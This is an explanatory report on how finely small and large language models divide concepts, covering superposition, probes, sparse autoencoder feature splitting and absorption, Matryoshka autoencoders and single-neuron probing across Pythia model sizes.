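# Concept granularity in small and large language models

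## What it means for a model's concept to be coarse or fine

Concept granularity is how finely a language model divides the things it processes. A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. In doing so, it learns to distinguish French from English, insults from jokes, and questions from orders. In this report, a concept is a distinction like these, which a person could describe and which sorts inputs into those that fall under it and those that don't. One model may group all sea animals together, while another separates fish from dolphins. Models range in size from tens of millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to hundreds of billions and more. The question is whether larger models divide the world more finely than small ones, or just differently.

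Concept granularity matters in practice for concepts like honesty or harm because developers use small models to judge, steer and monitor larger ones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models, which screen prompts and answers for harmful content, at 1 to 9 billion parameters. Guard models often work from a fixed list of harms, which can have gaps. The guards in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) had no category for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and assigns ambiguous and borderline prompts, which are harder for a smaller model, to the larger one. If a small model's concept of harm lumps together cases that a larger model tells apart, the small model's verdict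 cannot depend on the difference, even where it matters morally.

### How a model holds a concept

A model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes layer by layer. A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions, so texts can be compared by their positions in that space. If switching a sentence from English to French moves its point by roughly the same distance and direction whatever the sentence is about, that direction is the model's direction for "French text", and a point's position along it measures how French the input is.

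A feature is a property that a model represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's activations as a sum of feature directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each f is its strength on the current input. This is an approximation, and a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that it holds in some settings and fails in others.

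A neuron is a single unit whose output is one number in the list. A neuron that responds to only one feature, such as French text, is monosemantic. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of superposition, in which two features share one number. Suppose "French text" adds 1 to the number and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1. A positive value then means French, a negative value means a dog, and zero means neither. The code fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, that happens in one text out of 10,000. Using the number for French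 alone and always guessing "no dog" would be wrong in one text out of 100. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare, but it causes interference, meaning that one feature disturbs the reading of another.

A small model can seem to lack a distinction that it actually represents in neurons shared with other concepts. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a *sufficiently large* network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Under that definition, a small model's shared neuron may contain the same fine concepts as a large model's dedicated neurons, but with more noise.

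Researchers use three main tools to find concepts inside a model. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property from the activations. To probe for French, researchers label sentences as French or not, run them through the model and fit a weighted sum of activations that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Failure is even weaker evidence, because a probe can miss information that is present. In the French-and-dog example, a weighted sum recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a simple threshold recovers nearly all of it.

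A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and each entry in the list is a latent. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activations x into latent strengths, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where the function σ switches most latents off. A decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training mainly minimises

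‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty S for using too many latents, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. It is a bit like describing a soup from a pantry list of 10,000 ingredients. Leaving out the salt costs accuracy, and naming forty ingredients costs brevity. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a name.

The third tool, the steering vector, changes behaviour. To make one for politeness, researchers record the model's activations at one layer on a polite and a rude reply to the same request, then subtract the rude activations from the polite ones. Adding the difference back while the model writes should make its text more polite. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes versions that use a single pair and versions that average over many. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language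 Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found such vectors for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, though they do not always work. Even a vector that works may capture only part of a concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which a model may also represent in other layers and in other shapes.

### Four ways two models' concepts can differ

If a concept is a grouping of inputs, comparing two models means comparing how they group the same inputs. Suppose that, for a set of eight animals, a small model has the concepts "flying animals" (sparrow, bat) and "sea animals" (penguin, dolphin, trout, shark), but no concept that includes the other two, the spider and the scorpion.

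A larger model might *split* the sea animals into fish (trout, shark) and air-breathers (penguin, dolphin), which together cover the old group. It might *add* a group with no counterpart in the small model, such as arachnids (spider, scorpion). It might *merge* the flying and sea animals into one group of animals with a backbone. Or it might *reorganize* the animals by ancestry. This puts the penguin with the sparrow as birds and the dolphin with the bat as mammals, and no combination of the new groups reproduces "sea animals" or "flying animals". Reorganization makes it hard to rank models from coarse to fine, since "birds" is neither finer nor coarser than "flying animals".

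Two standard scores, precision and recall, help to tell these relations apart when we compare a new group with an old label. Precision is the share of the new group's cases that the old label covers, and recall is the share of the old label's cases that are in the new group.

| Larger model's group | Relation | Precision / recall against "sea animals" | Precision / recall against "flying animals" |
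|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Splitting | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Arachnids | Addition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Animals with a backbone | Merging | 67% / 100% | 33% / 100% |
| Birds | Reorganization | 50% / 25% | 50% / 50% |

When a concept splits, each piece has high precision but low recall against the old label, and combining the pieces should raise recall again. Merging produces low precision and high recall. Reorganization produces partial overlap in both directions. An added group scores zero against every old label, so finding it requires new labels or a method that needs none, such as the SAE.

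Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, read individual neurons in this way, but warn that high recall with low precision also describes a neuron in superposition. Such a neuron fires for unrelated concepts, like sea animals and tax law, rather than for one broader concept, so one has to check whether the extra cases have anything in common. To establish a merger, one also has to check whether the old distinction is gone. If a probe can still separate flying from sea animals in the larger model, that model has gained a general concept and kept the specific ones.

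### Model size, labels and dictionary size

Concepts can look finer because the model is larger. They can also look finer without any change in the model, if the labels are more numerous or more detailed, or if the SAE's dictionary is larger.

There is a decent theoretical reason to expect larger models to split concepts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on which words appear near it. They assumed that words appear together steadily less often the farther apart they are in a family tree of meanings. From this they proved that the most important dimensions separate broad branches and later ones separate finer branches. In their example, the first split is between plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from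 trees. A longer list of numbers keeps more of the fine distinctions without changing the broad ones, so on this account extra dimensions only split concepts. They found the same pattern in the word vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

But the length of a word's vector is different from the size of a language model, and real models are less orderly. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and Soffer (2025) compared more than 40 models with human categories from classic psychology experiments. Models built to read text matched the human categories better than much larger models built to generate it, so parameter count is evidently not the only thing that shapes a model's categories.

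The same model's concepts can look coarser or finer depending on whether the method used to study them relies on labels. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) ran 36,308 Reddit comments through seven models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each comment had one of 28 labels (27 emotions plus "neutral"), which the researchers also grouped into seven families and four sentiment classes. When they clustered the activations without labels, every model's activations divided most cleanly into two groups, roughly positive and negative emotion. This makes the models' emotion concepts look very coarse, but probes using all 28 labels recovered a good deal of the finer detail from the same activations.

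The models' written answers were also a poor guide. For a comment that human annotators had labelled "love", the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State", which could reflect a coarse concept or just a different choice of words. Without a list of options, the seven models named the annotated emotion in 8% to 16% of cases. With the list, the six larger models reached 21% to 27%, but the clusters in their activations hardly changed, so the list mostly helped them produce an allowed word.

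The number of examples matters as well as the number of categories. The Reddit set has 12,823 neutral comments and 39 labelled "grief", so a probe that misses grief may have had too few examples to learn from. The contrasting examples also determine which concept a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may have found nothing more specific than "person".

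Iyer and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. They measured how well each model's clusters matched the 28 labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is 1 for identical groupings and near 0 for chance agreement. The best score rose with size across three of Meta's Llama models, fell from the 2-billion-parameter to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and barely changed between two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the models also differ in design and training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The score also doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from splitting, merging or reorganization.

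The researcher chooses an SAE's dictionary size, which is its number of latents. Leask and colleagues fitted eight SAEs to the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The sparsity penalty alone can also produce finer latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so the penalty favours them even though the model's own features are still three colours and three shapes.

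Shi and colleagues report a starker case from Makelov and colleagues, who built artificial data with exactly two true features. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the SAE's own objective than the best two-latent dictionary. A dictionary can also have too few latents. One that is long enough for a small model may be too short for a large one, and would then omit the large model's extra distinctions even though they are present in its activations.

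## Feature splitting when a sparse autoencoder is enlarged

Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023, after fitting dictionaries of several sizes to one very small language model. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. Leask and colleagues describe one as firing on letters in base64 strings, one on digits, and one on strings that decode into ordinary text.

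A year later, Anthropic fitted three dictionaries, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, to one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents, such as those for certain chemical elements, had no predecessor in a smaller dictionary. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

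The 2023 team conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover the model's "true features", and that smaller dictionaries lump similar ones together. If so, one could measure a model's granularity simply by enlarging the dictionary until its latents stopped splitting and counting them, then compare the count with another model's. Later work gives several reasons to doubt that splitting stops at the model's own concepts.

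### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary might represent the same information as a smaller one in a different way, or it might capture information the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues distinguished these cases with a procedure they call SAE stitching.

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, each with twice as many latents as the one before. As the dictionaries grow, the reconstruction error falls from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rises from 35 to about 44 and then levels off. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from better-fitting latents rather than from using more of them at once. They also compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

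Each latent has a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model have directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them without any translation. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the longer dictionary, find the most similar latent in the shorter one.
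2. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma), call the latent *novel*. Otherwise call it a *reconstruction* latent, meaning that it rebuilds something the shorter dictionary already covers.
3. Add the novel latents to the shorter dictionary one by one and measure the error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent it resembles in the shorter dictionary. Then swap each linked group as a block, taking the old latents out and putting the new ones in.

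Swapping is necessary because a reconstruction sums the contributions of all active latents. If a dictionary holds two near-copies of a latent for the word "with", both fire on that word and the sum overshoots.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same experiments by Bussmann and Leask, compares the two smallest dictionaries, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger one has a latent for "with" that has a similarity of 0.99 to a latent in the smaller one. It also has a latent for "make sure", but the most similar latent in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary evidently doesn't capture the phrase through other latents.

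They then added each of the 1,536 latents to the shorter dictionary on its own:

| Latent in the longer dictionary | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 657 latents (43%) were novel, and adding all of them cut the error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask estimate that in longer dictionaries in general, about 35% of latents are novel and 65% are reconstruction latents. Random variation between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal length, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7.

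The two classes are not sharply separated, though, since nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error when added. Some of these may carry new information, but a near-copy of an existing latent could also lower the error without adding any. Shi and colleagues note that a common form of the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate the strength of features they have correctly identified, and a near-copy could make up some of the difference.

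Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the change to 0.4 for Gemma shows how much the choice depends on the model. It would therefore be unwise to draw conclusions about GPT-2 and Gemma by comparing their shares of novel latents.

Unlike adding latents, most individual swaps raised the error, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. This suggests that reconstruction latents mainly represent old information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if training had combined old latents instead of dividing them, so the linked groups did not form a simple tree.

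### Taking a fine latent apart

The 49,152-latent dictionary contains a latent for Albert Einstein. To see whether latents like this one can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the dictionary's latent directions. It rewrites each direction as a sum of about four meta-latents from a list of 2,304.

The latent for "Einstein" decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for "Rugby" decomposed into parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. To check that such descriptions are informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

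The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. This suggests that many fine latents are combinations of coarser ones, and that the larger dictionary assigns a single latent to a combination that a smaller dictionary could already express.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. The rest could be noise or whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights and does not test the model's activations or intervene on them. The experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-2 represents Einstein as one unit or as a combination of properties.

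### Why a sparsity penalty produces splits

We can use the earlier example of three colours and three shapes to calculate how strongly the training objective favours splits. Suppose the model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the input is a blue square. The six-latent dictionary switches on two latents, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2.

The nine-latent dictionary has a "blue square" latent that points halfway between the blue and square directions. By Pythagoras, the activation has length √2, so this latent fires at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the nine-latent dictionary does so with one active latent instead of two. This halves a penalty on the number of active latents and reduces a penalty on their total strength (the L1 penalty) by 29%, from 2 to 1.41.

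The three additional latents do not increase the loss, because the objective does not penalise the total number of latents. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the autoencoder could use 30 latents with three active at a time or 1,000 latents with one active, and the sparsity penalty would still favour the 1,000. Anyone who counted those latents would conclude that the model had 1,000 fine concepts when it had 30 simple ones.

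Something like this seems to happen in real models. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues looked in GPT-2 Small for a two-valued property related to a name's position in a sentence, and found it spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning, and the sets overlapped little. A person could not describe those latents as ten distinctions, so they aren't ten concepts by the definition used here.

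Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, follows the argument to its limit. Whenever an input needs two latents, a single latent pointing straight at that input would reconstruct it equally well with less total strength. With an unlimited dictionary, the best solution can therefore give every input its own latent. Inputs can share a latent without loss only if they lie along the same ray from the dictionary's constant term. Dorrell also derives a stopping rule: further latents bring no improvement once

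max ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ λ,

that is, once the reconstruction error on every single input is no larger than the penalty weight λ. The stopping point depends on the data and on a number the researcher chooses. It need not coincide with any inventory of concepts in the model.

### General latents with holes in them

A general latent can also lose only some of its cases to more specific latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words beginning with S. It fires on most such words, but a separate latent for "short" fires on that word instead.

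Gemma can still spell the word, so Chanin and colleagues checked where the information about its first letter was. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The "short" latent had therefore also carried the information that the word starts with S. They call this feature absorption and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

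The same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity explains why a parent feature's latent can fail to activate when a child feature is present. In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues made a parent feature occur in 25% of inputs and a child feature in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the SAE recovered both. But when the child occurred only alongside the parent, as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" does, the parent's latent did not activate on any input that contained the child.

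Keeping the parent's latent inactive when the child's latent fires reduces the average number of active latents without making the reconstruction worse. If each latent fires whenever its concept is present, the average is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. If the child's latent also carries the parent's direction, the parent's latent has to fire only in the 20% of inputs that contain the parent but not the child, and the average drops to 0.25.

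An absorbed latent has high precision and low recall against the original label, but so does a latent produced by a real split. A researcher comparing two models could therefore mistakenly credit one of them with the concept "sea animals except dolphins". Testing latents in combination helps distinguish the two cases. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A probe using both predicted the first letter much better than a probe using one, so the letter had split into two easily described pieces, which does little harm.

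Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity. The figure comes from a single spelling task and depends on hand-set thresholds, so it is little evidence of how often a latent for a concept like deception would fail to fire on cases it should cover. But absorption can occur wherever a general feature accompanies a specific one, and most concepts have special cases.

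### Why general and specific latents cannot coexist

Dorrell shows that the problem goes deeper than imperfect training. He studied an idealised form of SAE training, in which the encoder always finds the best strengths, and derived a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. For each latent d,

−cos(θ_d) ∈ Hull{ z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }.

The left side lists the negated cosine similarities between latent d's direction and the directions of all latents. On the right, z̄ is the latents' strengths after subtracting their averages, with each scaled so that its lowest value is −1. "Hull" means the region that these strengths span on inputs where latent d is off. Roughly, the other latents must vary enough while latent d is off for that region to include the values on the left. For instance, latents that point in similar directions must sometimes be off together.

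Whenever a latent for dogs is off, a latent for labradors is off too, so the labrador latent's scaled strength is always −1 in those cases and the region shrinks to a single point. The condition then requires −cos θ = −1, or cos θ = 1. The two latents would have to point in exactly the same direction, so they would not be usefully distinct.

An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a dog latent that fires on all dogs and a labrador latent. It can replace the dog latent with one for each breed, which is ordinary splitting, or keep the labrador latent and restrict the dog latent to other dogs, which is absorption. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting with one leftover category.

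Real SAEs seem to satisfy the condition on familiar text. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the kind of web text used to train it. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fires selectively on English text. On French Wikipedia it fires widely, including every time a grammatical latent fires, so the two become parent and child.

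The derivation covers the L1 penalty but not the quirks of particular encoders, and a dictionary can satisfy the condition without being optimal. Still, it implies that the method would remove the general latent as the dictionary grows whether or not the model has the general concept, so the latent's disappearance doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

### Coarse latents can be artefacts too

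The errors described so far make concepts look finer than they are. Small dictionaries can instead make concepts look coarser, by merging features that often occur together. Researchers call this hedging, and Shi and colleagues trace it to the reconstruction term rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose that "legal text" and "French text" each occur in 10% of inputs, that they occur together in 8%, and that the model represents them as perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose also that the autoencoder's dictionary has room for only one latent. If the latent points exactly at "legal text", it misses the French part whenever French occurs, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it points halfway between the two, it reconstructs French legal text perfectly and captures half of the squared length when either feature occurs alone, so the average error falls to 0.02. A researcher would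 then find one latent for French legal text, although the model represents the two features separately.

Dorrell finds a related effect in hierarchies. If a dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, an optimal solution must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, however different the two directions are.

Shi and colleagues point out that models themselves sometimes merge correlated features, in which case a dictionary with the same merged latent describes the model correctly. Only evidence from the activations, such as a probe that separates the two features, can show whether the model or the dictionary merged them. So when a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by narrow ones in a larger dictionary, the broad latent may have been too coarse, the narrow ones may be too fine, or both.

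### Which splits are worth having

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. They used single latents to detect labelled properties, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, in eight datasets. The effect of dictionary size varied from one dataset to another, so their tests offer little guidance on which size to choose.

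Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest a more principled criterion. Imagine sending a model's activations to a colleague who already has the dictionary. For each token, one has to state which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest messages at a given level of accuracy. With L₀ active latents out of D, and B bits to state each strength, a message needs at most about

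L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits. Splitting reduces L₀ but increases D, so this measure, unlike the sparsity penalty, includes a charge for a longer list.

For a typical GPT-2 dictionary, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activations would take 5,376. An extreme dictionary, with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text and only one active at a time, would take about 2,000 bits by the formula. The paper gives 13,993 for this case, apparently because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds. Either way, the typical dictionary takes the fewest bits.

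We can judge a single split the same way. Suppose again that legal text and French text each occur in 10% of inputs. An unsplit dictionary has one latent for each, while a split dictionary has three: one for legal text that isn't French, one for French text that isn't legal, and one for French legal text. If we record only whether each latent is on or off, a latent that fires with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits to record on average.

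| | Independent features (together in 1% of inputs) | Correlated features (together in 8% of inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average active latents, unsplit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active latents, split | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits per input, unsplit | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bits per input, split | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Splitting increases sparsity in both columns, but it reduces message length only when the two features occur together often enough to justify a separate latent for their combination.

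Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on SAEs for images of handwritten digits. The SAEs with the shortest messages had latents resembling pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries with more latents came close to memorising whole digits, while denser ones with fewer latents broke the digits into small fragments. The result is encouraging because strokes are reusable parts that a person might also pick.

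The criterion identifies an efficient description of the activations, but such a description can include a latent for French legal text even if the model always represents the language and the subject separately. The criterion is therefore better at ruling out useless splits than at confirming that a useful split matches a distinction in the model's own representations.

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchy would shorten the messages further. One could first encode whether the input concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and other animals. Ordinary SAE training can't produce this scheme, because the scheme makes two latents active for every bird.

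### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective so that general latents could survive. Their method takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and adds up their errors:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, they used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

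Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is latent number 40,000. In ordinary training, "starts with S" can stay inactive on the word "short" without making the reconstruction worse, because the later latent supplies its contribution. In Matryoshka training, the four smaller dictionaries don't contain the later latent. Their reconstructions get worse if "starts with S" is inactive, so the objective favours keeping it active.

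Bussmann and colleagues found that, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of comparable design. The standard SAE also used three latents on average to represent each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE used one.

The same thing happened with meaning as with spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, that latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a complete latent for female words and a specific one for "Lily".

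The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. But it was better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores on most tests held steady or improved, while other designs often got worse. Dorrell's result concerns the ordinary objective, so it doesn't conflict with these findings.

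So absorption looks largely fixable, at least on the tasks that Bussmann and colleagues tried. But finding both general and specific latents doesn't establish that the model uses a hierarchy of concepts, because, as Shi and colleagues observe, the nesting supplies one in advance. The researcher also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries. And since hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries, the innermost 2,048 latents are probably particularly prone to it.

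### Comparing models of different sizes

All of these experiments vary the size of the dictionary and keep the model fixed. They show that one model's activations can contain much finer structure than a small dictionary reveals, but they give no evidence that a larger model has finer concepts than a smaller one.

Feature splitting should make us slower to call a small model coarse. Bussmann and Leask report that the 768-latent dictionary for GPT-2 Small has one latent for weekdays in general, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for individual days. How coarse this 124-million-parameter model looks therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. A model can also represent a distinction without using it well. Shi and colleagues describe work showing that GPT-2 Small arranges the days of the week in a circle, yet answers only 8 of 49 test prompts about days correctly.

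A controlled comparison would use models that differ in parameter count but share an architecture, tokenizer, and training data. It would take activations from the same relative depth in each model and train one type of SAE on the same text for the same number of tokens. Even studies of a single model can change more than one factor at once. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, observed splitting across three main SAEs for one text-embedding model. The dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 9,216 latents, but the number of active latents also rose from 16 to 64, so one can't attribute the finer latents to dictionary size alone.

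Dictionary size is hard to hold constant across models because it can reasonably mean either the number of latents or the ratio of latents to activation dimensions. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 64 latents per dimension for a model with 512 dimensions, but only 8 for a model with 4,096. If both models get 32,768 latents, the larger one might have too few. At 64 latents per dimension, the larger model would have eight times as many latents as the smaller one, which would cause some additional splitting whatever its concepts were like. It is therefore sensible to fit dictionaries of several sizes to each model and check whether a difference between the models persists at an equal number of latents, at an equal ratio and at equal reconstruction error.

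Comparing different models would also require a different way to match latents. Cosine similarity works between dictionaries trained on one model, but different models' activations lie in different spaces. Researchers could instead match latents by the texts on which they fire. They would need several autoencoder training runs per model to estimate how many mismatches arise by chance, and at least one autoencoder design that resists feature absorption.

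A broad latent in the small model may correspond to several narrower ones in the large model even if the small model already distinguishes the narrower groups. Training a probe to separate those groups in the small model's activations can test for this. If the probe succeeds, the large model has not gained the distinction, though it may represent it more strongly or more cleanly.

Some of what such a study needs already exists. Researchers have fitted SAEs to several sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAE weights between models of different sizes and found that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. This is evidence against wholesale reorganization, but it is weaker evidence about rare, fine distinctions, which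 affect few inputs and so could differ between two models without much reducing their overall similarity.

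## Single neurons in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Comparing neurons across model sizes avoids having to choose the length of an SAE's dictionary, because a model's design fixes how many neurons it has. However, it can miss concepts that a model spreads over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with seven of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

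"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in ten collections. These included the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, capitalization, 21 compound words like "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation. The paper turned each feature into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a word is a verb.

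An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues instead used k-sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons. For each layer, they started with the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" cases. They then repeatedly trained a probe and kept the neurons with the largest weights, reducing k from 256 to 1. At k = 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron.

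They scored each probe on held-out text by combining its precision P and recall R into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. For each model they reported the score of the best layer. A high F1 at k = 1 means that some neuron closely tracks the label. If the score becomes high only at larger k, the model spreads the information over several neurons.

### What changed with size

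On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words were about equally concentrated at every size, which surprised the researchers. The smallest models had the most concentrated representations of some of the simplest features of plain text.

Individual features changed less regularly with model size than the averages did. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while others, according to Gurnee and colleagues, split into finer features. Many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern. With only one trained model at each size, it's hard to know how much of that variation is due to chance.

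The models' shape and the number of neurons per layer also change with parameter count. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 wider ones. Each layer has 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest, so the best neuron for a feature would probably score somewhat higher in the largest model even if its neurons were no cleaner. The features whose best neuron gets worse with size are therefore more interesting, since the larger choice of neurons can't explain them.

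Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a concept closer to honesty. They gave the models true and false statements of fact and expected to find a neuron for falsehood, but probes limited to a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy rose until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, they thought the probe was probably detecting something like confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

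More recent work shows that a model's design can matter more than its size. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) applied k-sparse probes for 58 concepts to 12 models. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer into many small networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token. Its single neurons matched the concepts much better than those of OLMo-7B, which uses all of its roughly 7 billion parameters for every token.

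Part of that gap may come from the test. Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens it received, which the model had already partly sorted, and they took the best result from a large number of experts. Still, if two models with similar parameter counts can differ this much, single-neuron scores are clearly a poor measure of how fine-grained a model's concepts are.

### The all-capitals example

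Gurnee and colleagues use text in capital letters to illustrate why a feature's best neuron might get worse in a larger model. A small model might have one neuron for all such text. A larger model might have separate neurons for different uses of capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. The general neuron would then be unnecessary, and a probe for a single neuron that detects all capitalized text would do worse.

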